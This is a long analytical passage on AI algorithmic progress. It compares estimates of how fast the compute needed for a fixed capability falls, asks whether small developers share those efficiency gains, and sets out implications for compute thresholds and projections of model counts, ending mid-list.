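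Sernau was right that companies could not stop competitors from matching a fixed level of capability for long, as prices show. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in December 2023. A year later, Willison found that the stronger GPT-4o cost $2.50 and that Google's cheapest model cost less than four cents. Competition had removed most of what OpenAI could charge for GPT-4-level capability, but its frontier model o1, the most expensive it offered at the end of 2024, still cost $30.

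Sernau was wrong about how others would catch up. He expected cheap adaptations to make training from scratch unnecessary, but 16 of the 18 organizations on Willison's list had trained their own models. The open-weight models that reached GPT-4's level came from expensive training runs by companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Open models have not surpassed closed ones either. In late October 2026, the best of them scored about half as high as the leading models on the Artificial Analysis index. Sernau also named Meta as the clear winner from open models, but Meta's flagship model is now closed.

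Only Anthropic's prediction is still too early to judge. The amount of compute in its plan was not a barrier, since GPT-4 had probably already used twice as much and ten other developers had passed the planned amount by the end of 2024. But the prediction was about the leaders of 2025 and 2026, and the evidence on them is mixed.

xAI, founded in 2023, shows that a newcomer could still catch up in 2025. Its Grok 4 scored 147.1 on Epoch AI's index that July, the same as OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier. It had the largest known training run, which few newcomers could afford, and by the summer of 2026 xAI was about eleven months behind. Since then Google has taken and lost first place on the Artificial Analysis index, so the leaders can at least catch up with each other. If Anthropic meant that newcomers would be shut out, its prediction could still come true. If "anyone" included the other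 leading companies, it looks doubtful, because the lead has kept changing. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader on Epoch AI's index since GPT-4 lost first place, with a typical stay at the top of about seven weeks.

Scharre's forecast has done best, because he treated the frontier and a fixed level of capability separately. A few companies lead, and many others have reached GPT-4's level at about the cost he expected. His main error was predicting that developers without access to the latest chips would be delayed by two to three years. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5's index score in under nine months. Chinese developers had better chips than he assumed, and benchmark scores may overstate their models' abilities, but the scores would have to be very misleading for the true delay to be two years.

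## Estimates of how fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

For the forecast about GPT-4, Scharre assumed that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, or falls 2.7-fold each year. Other researchers have since estimated yearly falls from about 3-fold to 60-fold. A capability that only the richest developers can train today would stay out of reach of a small developer for about four years at the slowest of these rates and about one year at the fastest.

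### How to estimate a yearly rate

Developers rarely retrain an old model with new methods, so researchers infer the rate from the models that developers have released. For each model they need a score, a release date and an estimate of training compute. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | January 2024 | 10^24 | 40 |
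| Q | January 2024 | 10^25 | 50 |
| R | January 2025 | 10^24 | 46 |

Ten times as much compute raises the score by 10 points, judging from P and Q, which use the same methods. P and R use the same compute, and a year of better methods accounts for the 6-point difference between them. With 2024 methods, a score of 46 would have taken 10^24.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^24. R reached it with 10^24, so the compute needed fell about fourfold in a year.

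With many models, researchers fit the same relationship statistically:

score = k × log10(compute) + g × years

The compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of 10^(g/k) each year, where k is the gain in score from ten times as much compute and g is the yearly gain from better methods. Small errors in k matter a lot because k is in the exponent. If Q had scored 46 instead of 50, k would be 6 and the compute needed would fall tenfold each year. If Q had scored 60, it would fall only twofold. Estimating k is hard because developers raised their compute and improved their methods at the same time.

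A simpler method is to choose a score and draw a line through the models that reached it with the least compute. Suppose the first model to score 50 used 10^25 FLOP, and two years later another did it with 10^23. The compute needed for that score fell a hundredfold in two years, or tenfold a year. This method requires no estimate of k, but only a few models determine each line, so one wrong compute figure can change its slope.

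### From text prediction to benchmark scores

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older test collection. They started from the Chinchilla formula for loss and let each parameter and each training token count for more every year. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two improvements combine as

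1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

where T_N, T_D and T_C are the doubling times for the efficient use of parameters, data and compute. If the first were 24 months and the second 12, compute efficiency would double every 8 months.

The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the compute needed falls 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives this range, rounded to 2–6-fold. But the estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared, so it is now mainly a historical figure.

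Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. They combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To estimate k, they looked only at families of models that one developer had trained with the same methods at different sizes. Leaving out distilled models, they had enough data for three families, all Meta's: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. On their scale, which uses natural logarithms, k averaged 0.168, and better methods added 0.297 a year at the frontier. The yearly fall in compute was therefore

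e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimates differed among the three model families. Llama 2 alone implied a fourfold fall in compute and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold fall, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Across the families, the 95% intervals run from 1-fold to 50-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried other ways of estimating the rate from their data. Estimating k from all models at once gave only 2.7-fold, but this is probably too low because it attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from better methods. A regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold, so the choice of estimation method alone can change the result about sevenfold.

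### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model, and it contributes to the access effect. It is easier to measure than progress at the frontier. Measuring frontier progress would require knowing how much compute 2023 methods would have needed to produce a 2026 model, and nobody will pay for the training run needed to find out.

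Followers can also catch up faster because they know the capability is possible, as they did after GPT-3, and can train on the first model's outputs.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up directly. Aaron Scher wrote it for the Technical Governance Team of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. At every fifth point on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for low compute. These are some of the results in the full post:

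| Minimum score | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |

The median across all score levels was 16-fold. Scher's average, weighted toward the levels he trusted most, was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

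The 60-fold figure depends heavily on the line for a score of 45. Without it, the weighted average falls to about 25-fold. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3, the first model in the data to score 45. OpenAI's o1 might have been first, but it had no compute estimate. About a week after Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute or less. Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its level of ability, so this drop does not mean that methods improved tenfold in a week.

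A commenter argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were responsible for most of the result. Scher removed both models and got the same median and a weighted average of 44-fold. The commenter then withdrew the claim and agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress, but still considered the method unreliable.

Choosing the model with the least compute at each capability level also tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an estimate of 200-fold, largely because of a few wrong entries in Epoch AI's database. The median is therefore a better guide than the average.

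Comparing two models provides a check that doesn't require fitting a line. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5 72B. The newer model used roughly a tenth of the compute and scored higher, which implies a fall of at least 40-fold a year. But this is a single case, and the newer model reasons at length before answering.

Scher's overall estimate for the following year was a 20-fold reduction in compute, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 a model would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's index score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the original's compute. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That date has passed, but Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its index, so the predictions cannot be checked against current scores.

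### Estimates from 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates separate effects of compute, release period and developer on the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The developer effects allow some developers to be more skilled than others at a given time, whereas a regression on only compute and date treats them all as equally skilled.

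Their model works with the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Ten times as much compute raised it by 0.789. Release in the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) instead of the first (October 2022 to September 2023) raised it by 0.692. Improvements shared by all developers therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of

10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5

The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the improvement averages roughly 3.5-fold a year. But models from the period in between had already gained just as much, so the estimate shows no further shared progress after mid-2024.

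Developers differed greatly in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. They also looked for the smallest training run that reached a fairly low score, 15% after correcting for guesses. The compute needed fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

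If those falls occurred between January 2023 and March 2025, when the data end, they come to roughly 6-fold and 60-fold a year. One dataset can therefore produce all three commonly quoted rates: about 3.5-fold a year for the average improvement shared by everyone, 6-fold for the lowest-compute models from major developers, and 60-fold for the lowest-compute models from any developer.

In Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence, *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Ho estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, but warns that the evidence is poor. He also accepts researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that one of Ho's own estimates may be badly distorted because it treats all developers as equally efficient. In *Recent and Forecasted Rates of Software and Hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland guesses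 6.3-fold a year. According to *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

Some lower estimates come from the cost of using models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as agreeing with the 2024 pre-training estimate. The agreement is weak evidence, because a model that is cheaper to run is not necessarily cheaper to train.

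Retraining an old model also gives a low estimate. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model at the level of GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026), so the cost fell 2.5-fold a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that hardware became about ten times cheaper per operation between 2019 and 2024. Excluding that hardware gain, the cost fell 59-fold over seven years, or 1.8-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the rate depends on the size of the training run.

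The table below compares the main estimates.

| Source | Basis | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | 3.5-fold | not given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgment of all the evidence | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) |
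| MIRI | Cheapest model at each index score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) to 57-fold (average) | 2–200 (80%) around an overall estimate of 20-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

Post-training can greatly improve a model's answers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher than those based on loss. Ho's review puts the gain from the first reasoning models at about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. A single tenfold gain spread over three years multiplies the yearly rate by 2.2, which would raise it from 2.7-fold to almost 6-fold. The rate would then fall back unless developers found a comparable improvement.

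Estimates also depend on the chosen level of performance, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* explains using image classifiers. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to save little. For a hard target, the old methods might need an enormous amount of compute, so better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

Distillation can produce extreme figures. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled 8-billion-parameter model scored 86% on a mathematics competition, slightly above a 235-billion-parameter model that took nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. But if both models had been trained on the same amount of text, the 6 × N × D formula would give a ratio of 29 at most. The larger figure makes sense only if it excludes the small model's pre-training and counts little more than the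 distillation.

Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate. Including them lowered it only from 6-fold to 5-fold, but developers often do not disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remained in the main estimate. Scher sees no reason to exclude distilled models from a measure of catch-up, since newcomers will normally use existing models if they can. He is right when the aim is to predict access, as long as the newcomer can obtain the stronger model's outputs.

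Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that models did better by 0.12 units of capability on benchmarks that leading laboratories report than on those they do not. The difference was not statistically significant, but with their value of k, a gain of 0.12 is equivalent to doubling compute. If only the newer model in a comparison had this advantage, a measured sixfold saving in compute would really be threefold.

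Most of the compute figures leave out post-training and the generation of synthetic data. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10% for the vast majority of the models he analyzed. That assumption is less safe for newer models. For Cursor's Composer 2, for example, about three-quarters of the compute came after the base model. Scher's analysis also uses each reasoning model's highest effort setting, which raises the score without adding to the training compute.

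### Years until a smaller developer can match a capability

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches 10^24 after

ln 100 / ln r years

The rents in the table are for H100s at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, and assume that price stays the same.

| Yearly fall | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Rent after two years |
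|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $21 million |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $5.3 million |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 3.9 × 10^23 | $740,000 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10^22 | $53,000 |

Arcee, Upstage and LG have each completed a training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a fixed capability fell 60-fold a year, developers of their size with the necessary skills could match a new 10^26 FLOP model in just over a year. If it fell 3-fold a year, they would need more than four years or a much larger budget.

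A legal compute threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering the same capability. After one year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 3.3 × 10^25 at the slow rate and 1.7 × 10^24 at the fast one. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites the full range of 3-fold to 60-fold, warns that continued progress could eventually let people train dangerous models on small clusters that no regulator monitors.

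The fastest rate, 60-fold a year, is unlikely to last for several years, because it would reduce the compute needed 216,000-fold in three years. Ho finds even a tenfold annual fall hard to explain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, since it implies a millionfold saving between two models with fairly similar designs. He suspects that much of the saving came from better data. A 60-fold fall is more plausible in the first year after a developer reaches a new level of capability inefficiently.

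The most reasonable estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10-fold to 20-fold a year for a newcomer who can copy known methods, hire experienced staff and train on stronger models' outputs. Such a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP one and a half to two years later, using 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's saving over GPT-4 implies a 2.9-fold fall a year, but that is a lower bound for this kind of developer because V3 outperformed GPT-4.

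A rate of about 3-fold fits a newcomer who learns of general improvements but has no access to stronger models' outputs or the leaders' unpublished methods. That developer would need about four years. Mertens and colleagues found that proprietary techniques contributed about as much as shared progress to the savings at their low score level, so lacking those techniques is a serious handicap. A developer who could not use even published improvements would take longer.

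## Whether developers with small training budgets get the same efficiency gains

Some improvements in training methods save a larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones. Researchers who estimate a single yearly rate of progress, such as 3-fold or 10-fold, usually assume that the share is the same for runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (MIT, November 2025, later revised) argues that most of the measured progress in pre-training came from two improvements that save a larger share in large runs. If so, developers with large budgets have gained far more from better methods than developers with small ones.

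### Experiments on old and new designs

The MIT team tried to account for the estimate that pre-training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, a tiny version of the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. It then swapped one component at a time and measured how each change affected the compute needed to reach the same loss.

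| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer | Normalizing them after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | less than 1.05-fold |

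The savings overlap. The team built a "Retro" Transformer with older versions of four components. Multiplying the separate savings suggested that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the team found that it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. At this tiny scale, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Multiplying that by published estimates of the gains from mixture-of-experts designs (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) gives a total of about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of the 22,000-fold figure.

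To find the missing progress, the team trained each design at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The modern and Retro Transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the newer components save about the same share at every size tested. The LSTM improved more slowly. The fitted curves for the Retro Transformer and the LSTM are

L = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089) (Transformer)

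L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067) (LSTM)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C:

C_LSTM ≈ 7.7 × 10^(−5) × C^1.328

Dividing by C gives the saving, which grows as C^0.328.

| Transformer compute (FLOP) | Loss | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Saving |
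|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 4.7 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14-fold |
| 10^18 | 3.8 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62-fold |
| 10^20 | 3.1 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280-fold |
| 10^22 | 2.7 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300-fold |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the saving from the Transformer by about 4.5, so a developer with 10^16 FLOP gains far less from it than one with 10^22.

The other scale-dependent improvement is the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. An earlier rule, from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, put most of any extra compute into larger models. By the MIT team's formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP but about 18 at 10^24 FLOP.

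For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team takes as typical of notable models in 2023, the total saving since 2012 breaks down into three factors:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6-fold from everything that saves the same share at any size, including mixture-of-experts designs

For the larger training run, the efficiency gains multiply to about 3,360-fold before rounding. The two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold. Over 11 years, these totals average 2.1-fold a year for the larger run and 1.3-fold for the smaller one.

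### How much depends on extrapolation

Only the first row of the LSTM table is close to the sizes the team trained. Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects that the paper uses tiny experiments to draw conclusions about runs about 100,000 times larger, and scale-dependence might itself change over that range. The total is also very sensitive to the slopes. With the measured values at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, a 25% smaller difference between the slopes would reduce the 3,360-fold saving to 485-fold, and a 25% larger difference would raise it to 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned Transformers.

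The finding that large runs gained more is more robust than the estimate of how much more. In each variant the team tried, the two scale-dependent improvements made up most of the total. But both improvements, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, are old, and a newcomer in 2026 would start with them whatever its budget. A series of growing Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year when the baseline is an LSTM, but when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, the series has only a constant twofold advantage from its mixture-of-experts design. Whether small developers are still falling behind therefore depends on more recent methods.

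Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, collects some of that evidence in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The MIT team treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold saving in compute. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the saving, but both found that it grows with compute.

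Reinforcement learning may also favor large models, because a model learns from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. If a small model solves one problem in 10,000 and a large one solves one in ten, the small model needs a thousand times as many attempts per success. Forethought thinks the gains probably depend on scale, but knows of no experiment that measures how much. Small developers can partly avoid the problem by training their models on a stronger model's worked answers.

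Filtering the training data, by contrast, seems to help small training runs more than large ones. Forethought cites a paper that found the benefit shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

Even a strongly scale-dependent method can help a developer catch up, because the saving depends on the performance the developer wants to match. In the LSTM table, a level that once required 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP now takes 10^22, which a mid-sized company can afford. Developers whose runs stay small gain less. Forethought, using an earlier version of the MIT paper, calculates that efficiency at a constant 10^18 FLOP doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, compared with every 7 months for developers who kept increasing their compute.

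### Where technical progress matters most

Mertens and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that technical progress matters most below the frontier, although one of the three, Neil Thompson, also worked on the scaling experiments. They used a regression on the MMLU-Pro scores of existing models, rather than training new ones, to separate the effects of compute, release period (which captures shared progress) and developer (which captures a company's own methods). The remaining variation is specific to the individual model.

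Compute explained 32% of the differences in score across all the models. Developer and period together explained about 21%, most of it due to the developer, and the remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Companies are inconsistent even with their own methods. Among models from major developers, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after the regression accounted for developer and period.

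The researchers then applied the regression to two changes over time. One is the rise in the best score, from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5. The other is the decrease in size of the smallest major-developer model that scored at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to NVIDIA's Minitron 4B. The table gives each factor's contribution to the change in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

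| Source of change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, extra compute accounted for more than 100% of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model. Compute's share of the best model's performance rose from 77% to 88%. In the second comparison, the score rose slightly even though compute fell 50-fold, because better methods more than offset the reduction.

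Both comparisons have a weakness. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, ten times Epoch AI's figure. With Epoch's figure and the same regression, compute would contribute about 2.1 instead of 2.9, still the largest contribution. NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting down a larger model of its own and training the result on the larger model's outputs. Minitron's compute figure of 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so a small developer starting from scratch could not have achieved the same 50-fold reduction in compute.

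The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The MIT scaling experiments measure how much compute a given method saves at different training scales, while Mertens and colleagues measure how much of an improvement came from methods and how much from compute. When a developer reaches the same score with less compute, the second approach necessarily attributes the whole gain to methods, even if the same methods would have saved more in a larger run. The papers also differ in what they mean by "small". Minitron used about 250,000 times as much compute as the 10^16 FLOP at which the scaling experiments found little progress.

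The regression data also allow two rough tests of whether efficiency gains depend on scale. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change over time in how steeply scores rise with compute, whereas the slope should have increased if recent improvements had favored large runs. Splitting the models of major developers into a larger and a smaller half suggests that larger models did benefit more. Dividing the period effect by the compute effect in each half gives a compute saving from shared progress of about 50-fold for the larger models and 1.7-fold for the smaller ones. This is weak evidence at most, because each half contains only 61 models and the estimate for the smaller half is statistically indistinguishable from zero progress.

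### Whether constrained developers would find other methods

Methods may favor large runs because the people who developed them were planning large runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this argument in an appendix. They accept that past progress favored large scales, and compare two simple models of capability:

capability = A × T

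capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the available algorithms, and T is training compute. In the first model, doubling A doubles every developer's capability. In the second, better algorithms help a developer only until A reaches its T. A developer with T = 10 gains when A rises from 5 to 10, which takes its capability from 50 to 100, but gains nothing from further improvement. A developer with T = 1,000 keeps gaining until A reaches 1,000.

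Under the second model, a developer with fixed compute would eventually stagnate. Cunningham and colleagues reply that such a developer would look for different algorithms. Researchers have little reason to look for ways to get steadily more out of a small training run while compute is growing quickly, but they would have a strong reason if it stopped growing. Economists call this kind of response directed technical change, and academic laboratories, which rarely have many chips, already practice it to some extent.

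It is plausible that a shortage of chips pushes developers to use compute more efficiently, but there is little evidence for this yet. The results from Chinese developers with limited access to chips are mixed. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, 01.AI got about 23 times as much from its compute as small developers did, but DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much, the lowest figure among the ten major developers. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which had plenty of chips, got about 60 times as much, so a shortage was clearly not necessary for efficiency, though it may have encouraged it at some companies.

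### What small training runs have gained

People keep retraining models of GPT-2's quality, which gives a more direct measure of progress in small runs. Karpathy's $73 run used nanochat, his set of programs for training a small chatbot from scratch. At October 2026 rental prices, $73 pays for about 27 hours on one H100, or roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The run implies that costs fell 1.8-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. Cunningham and colleagues give a higher figure, crediting better algorithms with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss, or about 2.5-fold a year.

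Either figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that small runs have gained almost nothing since the Transformer. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and the newer components in the MIT experiments together gave only a 1.33-fold saving, so most of the progress must have come from something those experiments left out.

Better training data is the most likely explanation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest text collection was OpenWebText, which contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They trained models on different combinations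 of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests.

Over the six years, newer data alone gave a 12-fold saving and newer recipes alone a 3.7-fold saving. If the two multiplied, the total would be 44-fold, but changing both together saved only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The combined saving in the MIT experiments was also smaller than the separate savings suggested.

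Small developers can benefit from a 15-fold saving because anyone can download the text collections and recipes. Patel and Han also suspect that better filtering matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. Large models can absorb more of it, and heavy filtering would force their developers to repeat the same text many times. But much of the research on model design went into making large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, which does little for developers who never attempt such runs.

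Public speed contests produce further savings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small model to a set loss as quickly as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report METR's estimate, based on interviews with contributors, that a 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labor. At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 70 successive 1% improvements and cost about $175,000. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

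Few small developers would fund this work on their own, because a 1% saving is worth 73 cents on a $73 run, compared with $1.9 million on a $190 million run. The contest works because contributors share what they find. A leading developer can afford far more of this research and has less reason to publish the results.

### The compute needed to discover improvements

A developer with few chips may fail to notice a good method. The fitted curves for the Transformer and the LSTM cross at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP, and below that the LSTM looks better. The MIT team fitted the curves to larger runs, so the exact crossing point is unreliable, but a researcher whose experiments were too small could have rejected the Transformer.

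Forethought points out that judging new methods also takes less skill in large runs. At a small scale, a promising method may save only a little compute, and careful tuning of the old method can hide the difference. If the saving grows to 100-fold at a larger scale, even a poor implementation clearly succeeds. A developer with more compute can therefore run more experiments and learn more from each one.

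Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. They cite similar estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open model. At that ratio, a developer with a $19 million final run would spend $190 million on total compute. A newcomer that copies known methods can spend much less, but will discover fewer methods of its own.

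AI systems that help with research add to its cost. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Small developers can rent similar systems, and if METR's result holds for other problems, they will be able to afford the cheapest improvements. They will still not be able to afford to test those improvements in a large run.

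### Who loses from secrecy

Comparing Flan-UL2 with Minitron gives a rough idea of what a developer loses without access to others' private methods. Shared progress alone would have reduced the compute needed about 7.5-fold. Moving from Google's average efficiency to NVIDIA's accounted for roughly another tenfold reduction. Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, and that companies with better methods can keep an advantage even while prices fall.

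Their estimates probably exaggerate how much of this advantage comes from secret techniques, because a company's effect in the regression also includes its data and the stronger models it can learn from. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, relied heavily on synthetic text, and Epoch AI treats them as a leading example of how such data can cut training compute. Another developer could know the method and still lack the text. The figures for small developers are also hard to interpret, because many small developers adapted existing models. The data include 770 entries from Hugging Face's leaderboard that derive from only 211 base models, and adapted versions generally inherit the base model's compute figure.

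Secrecy probably does the most harm to developers just behind the leaders. A private method might, for example, reduce the compute needed 10-fold in a run of 10^26 FLOP but only 1.5-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP. Without it, a company trying to match the leaders would need ten times as much compute, while a university laboratory doing the smaller run would need only 1.5 times as much. Keeping a method for improving data private could instead do more harm to small developers, since small models may benefit more from it. In that case, publishing the data would help them more than publishing a design made for large runs.

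### Diminishing returns and small budgets

Three members of the MIT scaling team had argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns would let small developers draw close to the leaders. They calculated that the gap in loss between a small developer and a leading one peaks at 0.20 and falls to 0.09 after ten years, but they assumed that both developers' methods improve at the same rate, 2.8-fold a year.

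The team's later experiments suggest the small developer would gain less. Cunningham and colleagues put their result at about 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If the small developer's methods improve only 1.5-fold a year and everything else in the calculation stays the same, the gap peaks at about 0.37 after 4.3 years. It is still 0.25 after ten years and takes about 19 years to fall to 0.09.

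The gap still closes in this version because both developers approach the same minimum loss and the small one keeps improving. It would stop closing if the small developer's chips and methods both stopped improving. Its methods could stall if every new method required a large run, but the GPT-2 results make that unlikely so far. Methods for small runs have kept improving by at least 1.5-fold a year without any new architecture as important as the Transformer.

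## Projections of model counts to 2028 and 2030

A legal compute threshold depends only on the size of a training run, even though better methods change what a developer gets from that run. Two 2025 studies projected how many models would exceed such thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April by Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives forecasts to the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, published in May, gives forecasts to 2030.

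Kumar and Manning expect 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. They expect 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by then, with an interval of 45 to 148. Epoch AI's central projection is 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. All three projections are cumulative counts of models, not developers.

### Dividing up the world's AI compute

Kumar and Manning start from all the computing used for AI and divide it in three steps:

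1. Project the total, which they expect to grow 4.1-fold a year.
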